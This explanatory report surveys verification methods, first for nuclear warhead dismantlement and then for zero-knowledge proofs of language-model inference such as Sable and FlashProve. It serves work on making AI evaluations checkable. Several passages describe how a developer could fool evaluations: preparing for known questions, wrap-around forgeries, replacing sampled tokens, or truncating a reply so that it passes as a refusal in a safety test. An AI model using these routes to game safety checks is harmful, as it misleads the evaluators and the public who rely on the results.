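For this kind of equipment, Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspectors bring n copies and let the host take apart all but two. If exactly two copies are rigged, the chance that both are left intact is 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% with ten copies.

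### A sensor that shows tampering

Inspectors may also want to leave sensors in a facility that the host controls. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, designed one that the host cannot secretly alter or replace. It is a small vial of the same kind of droplet-filled gel as the bubble detectors, with tens of millions of tiny beads added per cubic centimetre. A laser shone through the gel produces a speckled pattern that depends on the positions of all the beads and droplets.

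Before the inspection, the inspector records the patterns for a secret list of laser positions and angles. Afterwards, the inspector picks some entries from the list, and the host shines the laser at those settings and reports the patterns. If they match the recorded ones, it is the same sensor and no neutrons have set off its droplets. The inspector doesn't need to trust the host's laser or camera, because the host cannot predict the right patterns. Philippe and d'Errico estimate that each vial has about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ distinct settings, so recording them all would take most of a year even at a billion per second. In their laboratory tests, one to nine new bubbles were enough to change a pattern completely in the cloudier gels.

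To check a container, the two sides would expose it to neutrons too slow to trigger the droplets. Only the faster neutrons from fission would produce bubbles, so an unchanged sensor would indicate that the container held no uranium-235 or plutonium-239. The test would help inspectors monitor what leaves a dismantlement site, but it cannot show that an object is a warhead.

### Encrypted measurements and encrypted records

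Two later proposals return to digital cryptography. In *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, Turturica and Iancu (2023) trained a neural network to determine whether two resonance-fluorescence measurements came from matching warheads. They ran it under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

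All the data came from simulations, and the encryption software could handle only a cut-down network that used data from a single point on each object. That network classified every test case correctly without encryption and 93.4% with it. The encrypted version accepted no fakes but rejected more than a fifth of the genuine warheads, and the test took about 350 hours on one processor thread. The scheme also needs an independent authority to own the network, because a host who could study it might learn how to fool it.

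*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies zkSNARKs to warhead records. Each warhead has a "passport" that records every move, repair and change of status. After each event, the state that owns the warhead sends the other state a commitment to the new entry and a proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a plausible time. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can change earlier entries undetected. At agreed intervals, the other state can ask to see selected details, such as a location, and check them against the commitment.

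In the prototype, each proof was 384 bytes and took about 33 minutes to generate and about 23 milliseconds to check. However, a valid proof shows only that the records obey the rules. Perry and Zhukov assume the records are true, because a state that falsified its own inventory could lose track of its warheads and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancy. They expect inspections to continue alongside the system.

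### No treaty has used these methods

Kowitt and colleagues report that no state has tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state. An early version of the passport system was demonstrated to the US State Department in 2023, but no treaty currently exists that could use it. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding to avoid drastic steps for six months and saw little agreement on what should follow.

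In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November the US ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026).

### How inspectors know the reference is real

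Template checks work only if the reference item is genuine, because if it were a dummy, other dummies would match it perfectly. The usual evidence that it is genuine is where the warhead came from.

Hecla and Danagoulian describe inspectors who arrive unannounced at a missile base and choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile. A country that depends on its missiles to deter an attack has a strong reason to keep real warheads on them. The inspectors could also take warheads from several missiles and compare them.

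Both sides then escort the warhead to the inspection site under seals that are very hard to copy. The host takes it apart out of sight, in a room that nothing else can enter or leave, and puts the pit in a marked box. The inspectors use a Geiger counter to confirm that the unmarked boxes contain nothing radioactive.

American and European laboratories have rehearsed parts of this procedure, according to Engel and Danagoulian. Vavrek and colleagues still consider the authenticity of the reference an open question, because a complete answer requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

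### From warheads to models

Baker compares nuclear verification with checks on AI chips and large training runs, and concludes that, if states prepare, the main difficulties need not be worse than those nuclear negotiators have already overcome. The comparison does not cover proofs of test scores, so the parallels below are inferences from how the methods work, unless a source is cited.

In AI evaluation, a commitment to the model's weights, such as a hash, takes the place of the reference item. Vavrek and colleagues also use the word "hash" for a masked measurement of a warhead, but a physical hash tolerates small differences between items. Engel and Danagoulian expect pits to match even if their ages differ by almost ten years or their dimensions by a fraction of a millimetre. Changing one weight in a model produces a different hash, so even a slightly retrained model needs a new commitment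 and a new test.

For AI, the equivalent of asking whether the reference is genuine is asking whether the committed model is the one people use. The argument about deployed missiles also roughly applies. A developer wants a capable model to answer its paying customers, so a commitment to weights taken from its working servers at an unannounced time would be more convincing than one to weights it had prepared for a test.

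A warhead check shows that two things are the same, whereas an evaluation is meant to show how a model behaves. Checking that two files are identical is easy, because their hashes can be compared. A score is closer to an attribute check and has the same weakness: a developer who knows the questions can prepare for them, just as a host can prepare for known thresholds. The MIT protocols guard against prepared fakes by leaving the choice of angle to the last minute. An evaluator could similarly choose the questions after the developer has committed to the weights.

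Physical measurements are noisy, so the two sides have to agree how large a difference counts as cheating. Vavrek and colleagues suggest an alarm at five standard deviations to avoid rejecting genuine warheads, or at three to catch more fakes. A proof about exact arithmetic doesn't require this tradeoff. But a neutron count has a clearer meaning than a test score, which is why *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* objects to the parallel. It cites a pair of Soviet-designed missiles that looked identical from outside but carried different warhead configurations, only one of which a treaty banned.

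The MIT masks are meant to hide a warhead's shape as well as its materials, but the host needs a new mask for each angle. Any number of people can check the same zero-knowledge proof without learning more about the model's weights. However, the proof can still reveal the model's architecture, which developers often regard as highly sensitive, according to Baker and colleagues.

The biggest difference is that a model is a file rather than a physical object. Guards can watch a warhead, inspectors can seal it, and the host can eliminate it by dismantling it. A developer can copy a model exactly, test one copy, alter another and delete a third, so sealing one server gives no assurance about copies elsewhere. But the commitment fixes the file's contents wherever it is stored, so an inspector doesn't need custody of the file to know that it hasn't changed. The developer can keep the weights on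 its own computers throughout the test, provided it can prove that the computation used them.

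## How is a neural network's computation turned into a zero-knowledge proof?

To prove that a computation used the committed weights, a developer first has to rewrite the model as exact arithmetic on whole numbers. A language model is a stack of nearly identical layers, so most of the work lies in proving one layer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. The process has six stages:

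1. The developer rounds the weights to integers (quantization) and replaces every other operation with an integer version.
2. It commits to the integer weights.
3. It writes the integer model as a circuit, a long list of additions, multiplications and table lookups.
4. It runs the model on a question and records every intermediate value. Cryptographers call this record the witness.
5. It commits to the witness and generates a proof that the weights and the witness satisfy every equation in the circuit.
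6. The verifier checks the proof against the question, the answer and the commitment to the weights.

Each layer of Qwen2.5-32B takes in 5,120 numbers per token and outputs 5,120 updated ones. The table lists the steps in between in simplified form. Sum-check verifies long sums, a lookup shows that a number appears in a published table, and a range check shows that a number lies between two limits.

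| Step | What it does | How the proof covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Scales each token's numbers to a standard size | Lookups and range checks |
| Queries, keys and values | Multiplies the numbers by three weight matrices | Sum-check |
| Attention scores | Multiplies queries by keys to rate how relevant each earlier token is | Sum-check |
| Softmax | Turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 | Lookups and range checks |
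| Mixing | Averages the values using those shares, then multiplies by a weight matrix | Sum-check |
| Second normalization | Scales the numbers again | Lookups and range checks |
| Expansion | Multiplies by two larger weight matrices | Sum-check |
| Activation | Bends one set of results along a curve called SiLU | Lookups |
| Contraction | Combines both sets and multiplies by a last weight matrix | Sum-check |

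The model generates each token in a separate pass, but the prover only has to prove one pass over the finished text. The model's scores for the possible tokens at each position depend only on earlier tokens, so this single pass reproduces all the scores the software used to pick the tokens.

The witness is still very large. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion intermediate values, almost 20 times the number of weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the size of the witness among the main reasons that proving a model takes far more resources than running it.

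### Whole numbers that must not wrap around

Quantization stores each weight as a small integer multiple of a shared unit. If the unit for one column of a matrix is 1/2,048, a weight of 0.0473 becomes 97, because 97/2,048 is about 0.0474. Sable limits weights to integers from −127 to 127.

The circuit does its arithmetic in a finite field, which in the simplest case means the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime number p. Counting past p − 1 wraps around to 0, as on a clock. Division by anything except 0 is exact, and a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Most of the checks in a proof depend on this limit.

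Clock arithmetic also lets a prover cheat. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9, so a prover could claim the sum is 9 when it is really 110. In Sable, p is 2,130,706,433, and Solberg puts limits on every equation so that neither side can reach p. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers stays below about 537 million. In a test on a small model, Solberg built a forgery that used wrap-around to change every generated token. The verifier rejected it, but would have accepted it if one of the limits had been slightly looser.

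### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, but Freivalds' algorithm checks a claimed product C with only about 3n². It picks a random vector r and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. With n = 5,000, that takes 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion.

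Suppose the prover claims that AB = C for these matrices, with each inner bracket showing one row:

> A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]  B = [[2, 0], [1, 3]]  C = [[4, 6], [10, 12]]

The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 5), and computes both sides:

- Br = (2, 16), so A(Br) = (1×2 + 2×16, 3×2 + 4×16) = (34, 70).
- Cr = (4×1 + 6×5, 10×1 + 12×5) = (34, 70).

The results match. If the prover changes the 10 in C to 11, Cr becomes (34, 71) and the verifier detects the mismatch. The check takes little computation because the verifier multiplies matrices only by vectors, not by other matrices.

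That error would go undetected only if the first number in r were 0. More generally, if the verifier draws the numbers in r at random from a field with q elements, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/q. With Sable's prime, that limit is about one in 2 billion. A full proof contains many such checks, and a cheating prover can keep trying, so Solberg draws the random numbers for these checks from a larger field built on the same prime, with about 2^124 elements.

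The prover must fix C before learning r. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 5) could replace the second row of C with (15, 11), since 15 + 5×11 is also 70.

Proof systems use this idea in several forms. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) uses the powers of one random number as the multipliers, just as 1 and 5 are the first two powers of 5. For an *a* × *n* matrix times an *n* × *b* matrix, the circuit then needs roughly *an* + *nb* constraints instead of *anb*.

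### The sum-check protocol

The random-vector check requires the verifier to read all three matrices, but in a model proof they are secret, very large or both. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, reduces the task to checking a single value from each matrix.

The values come from an extended version of the matrix. If we number the rows of A as 0 and 1, we can define row x as (1 − x) times row 0 plus x times row 1. Setting x to 0 or 1 gives the original rows, while row 2 is −1×(1, 2) + 2×(3, 4) = (5, 6). We extend the columns the same way.

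Suppose the verifier picks row 2 and column 3 at random. The extended C has the value 22 there. If C really is AB, then 22 must equal row 2 of A times column 3 of B:

> C(2, 3) = A(2, 0)·B(0, 3) + A(2, 1)·B(1, 3) = 5×(−4) + 6×7 = 22

The prover could convince the verifier of this sum as follows:

1. The prover replaces the position 0 or 1 in the sum with a variable k. This gives A(2, k) = 5 + k and B(k, 3) = 11k − 4, whose product is g(k) = 11k² + 51k − 20. The prover sends g.
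2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −20 + 42 = 22.
3. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 360.
4. The prover reveals that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 40, with evidence that both values agree with its commitments. Since 9×40 = 360, the verifier accepts.

If the prover had changed the 10 in C to 11, C(2, 3) would be 18, and the prover would have to send a false quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a check at a random k from a large field would almost certainly show that the quadratic was false.

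A 2 × 2 matrix needs only one round. For larger matrices, the protocol writes the position k in binary and handles one binary digit per round, halving the number of terms. A sum of 4,096 terms therefore takes 12 rounds. According to Solberg, the chance that a false claim is accepted is at most nd/q, where n is the number of rounds and d is the degree of the polynomials. With 12 rounds of quadratics and q = 2^124, this bound is about 10⁻³⁶.

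The prover covers a whole model by working backwards from the answer. A sum-check reduces a claim about a layer's output to one claim about its weights and another about its input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the next sum-check can start there. The claims left at the end are about the question, which the verifier already has, and the weights, which the commitment fixes.

### Looking up what is hard to calculate

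Softmax, normalization and activation functions involve exponentials, square roots and division, which are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. Polynomials can approximate them, but Zhaohui Wang (2026) notes in *NanoZK* that the errors accumulate.

Most systems use tables instead. After quantization, an activation function has a limited number of possible inputs, so anyone can calculate all the outputs in advance. The prover then shows that every input-output pair in the witness appears in the published table. Sable and *zkLLMPoT* both do this with sums of fractions:

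> 1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_N) = the sum of m(v)/(Z − v) over every table entry v

Here a₁ to a_N are the values the prover looked up, and m(v) is the number of times it looked up v. Suppose the table contains 0 to 7 and the prover looked up 3, 5 and 3. Both sides equal 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5). If the prover had used 9, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 9), a term the right side cannot produce. The verifier compares the two sides at a random Z. For a table of pairs, the prover first combines each pair (x, y) into the single number x + βy, using a random β.

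This method can fail in a finite field where p counts as 0, because p copies of the false entry 9 would add up to p/(Z − 9), which is 0. The 16,384-token text needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so Solberg divides them into groups of at most 2^30, or about 1 billion.

The prover needs a range check whenever the model rounds a number, and a table of consecutive integers serves as one. Suppose a step divides 1,237 by 16 and keeps the whole part, 77. The circuit contains the equation 1,237 = 77×16 + 5. Without a range check, the prover could claim a result of 70 and a remainder of 117, because 70×16 + 117 also equals 1,237. Requiring the remainder to appear in a table of the integers from 0 to 15 prevents this.

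Normalization divides each number in a list by the root mean square of the whole list, and a square root is easier to check than to calculate. In Yunxiao Wang's method, the prover supplies the root as an integer R and then proves that R² ≤ Q + 1 < (R + 1)², where Q is the mean of the squares, rounded down. For the list 3, 4, 5, 6, the squares add up to 86, so Q is 21. Q + 1 is then 22, which lies between 4² and 5², so R must be 4. A real system first scales the numbers up so that rounding to an integer loses less precision.

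Softmax combines several of these methods. Suppose three earlier tokens have attention scores of 12, 10 and 7.

1. The prover subtracts each score from the highest, which gives 0, 2 and 5. Range checks confirm that no difference is negative, and one difference has to be 0, so the prover cannot lie about which score is highest.
2. The prover looks up e⁰, e⁻² and e⁻⁵. Sable's table multiplies each exponential by 1,024 and rounds it, which would give 1,024, 139 and 7.
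3. The prover divides each number by their total, 1,170. The shares are 0.875, 0.119 and 0.006, close to the exact softmax values of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006.

A table with a row for every possible input can become too large. A 16-bit input needs 65,536 rows, and a 32-bit input needs more than 4 billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that splits long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *zkLLMPoT* similarly split exponentials into factors. For example, e⁻³·⁷²⁵ equals e⁻³ × e⁻⁰·⁷ × e⁻⁰·⁰² × e⁻⁰·⁰⁰⁵, so four tables with ten rows each can replace one with 10,000 rows, though this adds a few multiplications.

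### Commitments that open at one point

At the end of a sum-check, the verifier needs one value of the extended matrix, such as A(2, 4) = 9, and evidence that it is correct. The prover provides this evidence using a polynomial commitment, which binds the prover to one polynomial and later allows them to prove its value at any chosen point. An ordinary hash of the weights wouldn't work, because the verifier would need the whole file to check it.

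Sable builds its commitment from hashes. The prover treats a list of m numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at 2m points. Two different polynomials with m coefficients agree at fewer than m points, so changing even one weight changes more than half of the values. The prover hashes the values in groups, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which is the commitment. Later the verifier asks for values at random positions, and the prover supplies them with the other hashes needed to recompute the commitment. Further steps link those values to the claimed result.

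Other commitments use elliptic curves, which give much shorter proofs. In *NanoZK*, the proof for half a layer is about 3.5 kilobytes, whereas Sable's proofs exceed 100 megabytes. But some elliptic-curve schemes, such as KZG, need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates public values from a secret number and then has to destroy the number, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

Yunxiao Wang explains that an older system, Groth16, needs a new setup for each circuit, while PLONK can reuse one setup for all circuits. PLONK's setup is also updatable, meaning other people can add their own secrets to it. A forger would then need every secret, so if two rival states both contributed, each would have to trust only itself. Wang writes that the paper's own system needs no trusted setup, but also that it uses "universal and updatable" reference strings, so a verifier would want to know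 exactly how those strings were generated.

The elliptic-curve scheme in *NanoZK* needs no trusted setup, but a large quantum computer could break it. Hash-based commitments also need no trusted setup, and Xia and colleagues describe them as plausibly safe against quantum computers.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the protocols described so far, the verifier repeatedly sends random numbers to the prover. A Sable proof uses about a million of these numbers, and a developer that wants to convince the public cannot run the protocol separately with everyone.

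The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for the prover and verifier to interact. Whenever the prover needs a random number, it hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result. In the matrix example, r would come from a hash of A, B and C. A prover who changed the second row of C to (15, 11) would get a different r, and the forged matrix would no longer pass the check. Anyone can later recompute the hashes to confirm that the prover used the right numbers.

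However, the prover can now privately alter its messages and hash them again until it gets a challenge that lets a false proof pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, the probability that any of Q attempts succeeds is at most about Qε. Solberg calculates that ε is 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, partly because the prover must solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes before it learns which positions it has to open. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of a forgery would be about one in 550 billion. The calculation assumes that the hash function's outputs are perfectly random, and researchers have found protocols where that assumption fails.

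### Proofs of proofs

Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can write the verifier's steps as a circuit and prove that the verifier would have accepted the proof. This technique, called recursion, can shrink a large proof or combine many proofs into one.

Yunxiao Wang uses recursion to handle a version of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The prover cuts each matrix into small segments, proves each segment separately, and then merges the proofs in pairs until only one proof remains. The system alternates between two elliptic curves because a proof made on one can be checked efficiently on the other.

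*NanoZK* proves each layer separately and does not merge the proofs. The commitment to each layer's output must match the commitment to the next layer's input. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could run the real layers on unrelated inputs. Because the proofs are separate, many machines can work on different layers at once.

Recursion is harder for hash-based proofs because the recursive circuit has to include every hash step the verifier performs. Solberg reduced those steps from 17.8 million to 4.2 million for a 4,096-token proof. Sable does not yet have a complete recursive version.

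### Where zero-knowledge comes in

The sum-check protocol does not hide the weights on its own. In the example, the verifier learned that A(2, 4) = 9, which is an equation in the four entries of A. With three more equations from other random points, the verifier could usually work out the whole matrix.

The same thing can happen with a full model. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and each proof opens every committed column of weights at 153 random places. Solberg calculates the share of the encoded weights that someone would hold after T proofs:

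> share = 1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

The encoding contains twice as many values as there are weights, so anyone who collects half of the values can recover all the weights. Collecting that many takes about 19,000 proofs. A developer that proved each answer in a 500-question safety test separately would reveal all of its model's weights after 38 tests. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

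To make such a proof zero-knowledge, the prover adds random numbers wherever the verifier sees something. It includes random values in each committed column, so the few values it opens look random. In the sum-check, it can commit to a random polynomial h and prove the sum of g + ρh, where the verifier chooses ρ after the prover has fixed h. The verifier then sees only the masked polynomial.

A commitment contains a limited amount of this randomness, which can run out. According to Solberg, the commitment in Anthropic's FlashProve system can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project, proposes removing the limit by opening the committed weights inside the zero-knowledge proof, where the verifier never sees them.

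### What the proof reveals about the architecture

A proof usually reveals the model's architecture because the verifier needs the circuit to check the proof, and the circuit shows how many layers the model has, how wide they are and which operations they contain. Sable's verifier also needs the model's lookup tables, rounding rules and scaling factors.

Even if the verifier doesn't see the circuit, the size of a proof could reveal something about the model's design. Each proof in *NanoZK* is about 3.5 kilobytes regardless of the layer's width, so Zhaohui Wang argues that proof size reveals nothing further about the design. But the verifier receives separate proofs for each layer, and the number of proofs could reveal how many layers the model has.

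*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) hides the architecture as well. It represents a network as a graph in which each node is a basic matrix operation, and it gives all operations a standard interface so that the same method can connect any of them. The prover reduces a claim about the final output to claims about the individual operations, then uses recursion to produce an outer proof that it did this correctly. The verifier sees only the outer proof and never the graph. For M operations on n × n matrices, proving time grows in proportion to Mn², while proof size and checking time grow only with the logarithm of Mn.

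Song wants to hide the number of layers, their width and the number format from customers of commercial models. The verifier would see only upper limits on the model's size. The current version still fixes the rough dimensions of a standard model, and Song leaves hiding architectural differences to later work.

### When the proved answer differs from the usual one

AI companies usually run models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Because of rounding, a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

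Graphics chips add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many requests they process together. The same model can therefore give slightly different results for the same question. If a difference changes one token, every later token may change too. An exact proof requires a calculation with only one right answer, so systems such as Sable prove the computation of an integer version of the model.

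The integer version behaves a little differently from the original. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on a standard collection of Wikipedia text and found that their most likely next token matched at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's. A common 8-bit floating-point version raised perplexity by only 0.7%. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with its 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

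Lookup tables don't seem to be the main cause of the gap. Zhaohui Wang used 16-bit tables with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters and measured a perplexity change of less than 0.0001. Solberg traced about a third of the gap in Qwen2.5-32B to storing queries and keys as 8-bit integers. Wider integers would close that part of the gap, but Solberg estimates that they would increase proving time by 30% to 68%.

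These differences can affect test scores. The integer version of another model, Qwen3-32B, scored 1.7 percentage points lower than the original on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Most of the loss came from a change of style. The integer version began 527 answers with step-by-step working, compared with 92 for the original, and was right less often when it did. The same kind of change could affect the results of a safety test.

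A proof of the integer model's score therefore applies only to that model. Solberg solves this by serving the integer model to users too, and Sable includes software for this. The integer model also has strict limits on its intermediate values, and if a question pushes a value past them, even an honest developer cannot produce a proof. This did not happen in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. But Song points out that even rare failures leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden values.

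Song instead leaves the floating-point model unchanged and accepts small rounding differences. The developer records the values between operations while the model runs and commits to them. The proof then covers a random sample of operations. For each one, it shows that the recorded output is within the rounding error expected from that operation. Errors cannot build up because each check starts from the recorded input. In tests covering 1.85 million blocks of matrix products from five models, the method never rejected an honest result.

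Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, a developer could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. This guarantee may be enough to catch a company that quietly serves a cheaper model, but in a safety test, changing a few words could turn a dangerous answer into a refusal. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to 10% would raise the number of sampled items from 315 to 2,073 and the amount of proving work by a factor of about 6.6.

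## How large a model can be proved, and at what cost?

FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, can prove which token Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) would produce next. The proof needs only one graphics processing unit (GPU) but takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Two years earlier, a system called zkLLM took more than 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

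These figures are hard to compare without knowing what each proof covers. Some systems prove a whole reply, some a single token and some only one layer.

### From image recognition to GPT-2

Early systems proved small networks. zkCNN (2021) adapted the sum-check protocol to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Other projects, such as ezkl, translate a model into a circuit for general-purpose proof software, but this approach scales poorly. When Zhaohui Wang tested ezkl on networks of increasing width, it ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine before reaching the width of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

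zkLLM (2024) was the first of these systems to reach models with billions of weights. It combines sum-checks for the matrix products with a lookup method for most other operations and a special protocol for attention. According to Solberg, its largest reported test took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by Llama 2 13B on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, but the prover has to do that only once. For the 7-billion-weight version of the same model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to generate a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The proof was only 183 kilobytes, because zkLLM uses elliptic-curve commitments.

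zkLLM also works in a very large finite field. No intermediate value can reach the point where it would wrap around, so the prover doesn't need the strict limits that Sable places on every equation. But each number is too long for a computer to handle in one step, which slows down all the arithmetic. FlashProve and Sable use much smaller fields, whose numbers fit the processor.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves a run of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor without a GPU. The paper reports 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. Solberg notes that it does not state the number of tokens, so the time per token cannot be calculated from these figures.

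### Whole models, single layers and projections

The largest model in this literature is ZK-DeepSeek, Yunxiao Wang's provable version of the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3. The final proof stays the same size however large the model is. This shows that Wang's recursive method can describe a model of that size, but it doesn't show how long the prover would need to prove one reply, which includes proving all the segments and merging their proofs.

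NanoZK's layer-by-layer measurements cover much less than a full language model. Zhaohui Wang found that the expansion and contraction steps of a layer took about 6.3 seconds to prove at every width up to GPT-2's 768. The time was constant because the circuit has a fixed number of rows, some of which narrower models leave empty, so the result is little evidence of how long wider models would take. The attention steps did take longer to prove as the width grew.

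Wang proved complete layers only up to a width of 128, and projects that proving all of GPT-2 would take about two minutes on 12 GPUs. The actual test used one ordinary processor, where proving layers in parallel was only 2.66 times as fast as proving them one at a time because the parallel jobs competed for the same memory cache. Separate GPUs would avoid that problem.

DeepProve covers more of the computation. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe it as proving the full inference for every token a model generates in response to a prompt. Its public code repository lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working models. For these, the proof covers all the layers, from converting the tokens into numbers to picking the highest-scoring next token.

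In its documentation for *DeepProve*, Lagrange advertises proofs "up to 1000x faster" than those of existing systems, and verification 671 times faster. Such ratios depend heavily on the older system, the model and the hardware in the comparison. They cannot be used to calculate the resources needed to prove a particular reply.

Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, says it can prove 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 (a newer data-centre GPU than the A100), according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The test used a single text of about 16,000 tokens, the system's current limit, and the company labels the results "alpha". noze found no software that outsiders could run to check the figure, and no statement of which proof system the company uses.

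### How FlashProve handles 400 billion weights

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, using a public version of the model with 4-bit weights. A provider would use the system as follows:

1. The provider commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes on one H100. Each client downloads the resulting 6.5 MB commitment once.
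2. The provider answers requests and saves them for later proving, usually in batches of 24.
3. For each batch, the GPU runs an integer version of the model over the saved texts and produces a proof of 18.78 MB for each request.
4. The client checks the proof on an ordinary processor. Pogorelec reports that this takes about 17 seconds with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one.

Maverick takes much less computation to prove than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. By Solberg's count, a token uses 16.15 billion of the 400.7 billion weights, or about 4%. The commitment covers all the weights, but the proving work grows with the number that each token uses. A conventional model with 400 billion weights uses all of them for every token, so FlashProve's result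 doesn't show that anyone could prove one with a similar amount of computation.

Even the 4-bit weights are too large for the H100's 80 GB of memory. They take up 232 GB, according to 杨's *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026). FlashProve therefore keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and sends them to the GPU in segments about the size of a layer, clearing each segment before loading the next. The host needs about 290 GB of memory, but the provider doesn't need a cluster of GPUs.

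Batching has a large effect on speed. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives these results for requests of 1,024 tokens:

| Requests per batch | Tokens per second |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 17.41 |
| 24 | 111.23 |
| 64 | 123.31 |

Proving a single request takes about 59 seconds. Proving 24 requests together takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each, probably because they share much of the work of loading and processing the weights. Increasing the batch from 24 to 64 requests raises the speed by only 11%, and the larger batch is unreliable on an 80 GB card. With batches of 24, a customer waits almost four minutes for a proof, but this matters little in an evaluation, where the proofs can run overnight.

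Because FlashProve uses hash-based commitments, each proof is 18.78 MB, about 100 times as large as zkLLM's proof for Llama 2 7B, but still a manageable download. Unlike zkLLM, FlashProve also includes a formal proof of its protocol's guarantees, written in the proof assistant Lean.

### One proof normally covers one output token

FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token the model reads, including the prompt, so it is not the rate at which the system confirms tokens of a reply. Solberg reports that, by default, each proof checks only one output token, the model's highest-scoring choice to follow the text in the request.

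At 24 proofs every 223 seconds, the GPU confirms about one output token every nine seconds. Checking a 300-token answer this way would take 300 proofs, about 46 minutes of GPU time and 5.6 GB of data.

An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply in one proof, but it does not require each token to be the model's top choice. If the integer model differed from the 16-bit original's replies on 6.8% of tokens, the lower of the two measured rates, a 300-token reply would contain about 20 tokens that were not the integer model's top choice, and a strict check would reject it.

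The looser setting also lets a provider cheat more, and how much more depends on the exact criterion. An evaluator who wants to rely on whole replies would need to know which wrong tokens the check could accept.

A single token can be enough for some tests, such as a multiple-choice exam where the model may answer with just A, B, C or D. But in a safety test, one token rarely shows whether the model refused, because a reply can open with an apology and then give the dangerous instructions.

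FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as if it were complete. In a safety test, a developer could keep an opening warning, delete the instructions that follow, and present the result as a refusal. The proof would still be valid for the remaining tokens, so an evaluator would need a separate check that the model had stopped at that point.

### FlashProve's other limits

Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 English words, which is enough for a short question and answer but not for a long document or an extended chain of reasoning. Even school mathematics can use much of this limit. When Solberg tested two Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, some answers ran past 256 tokens, and the limit on the answer alone had to be raised to 1,024.

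Raising the length limit would take much more computation, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of attention scores. At 1,024 tokens, attention is a small part of the proving work, but in Sable's proofs of 16,384 tokens it accounts for about half.

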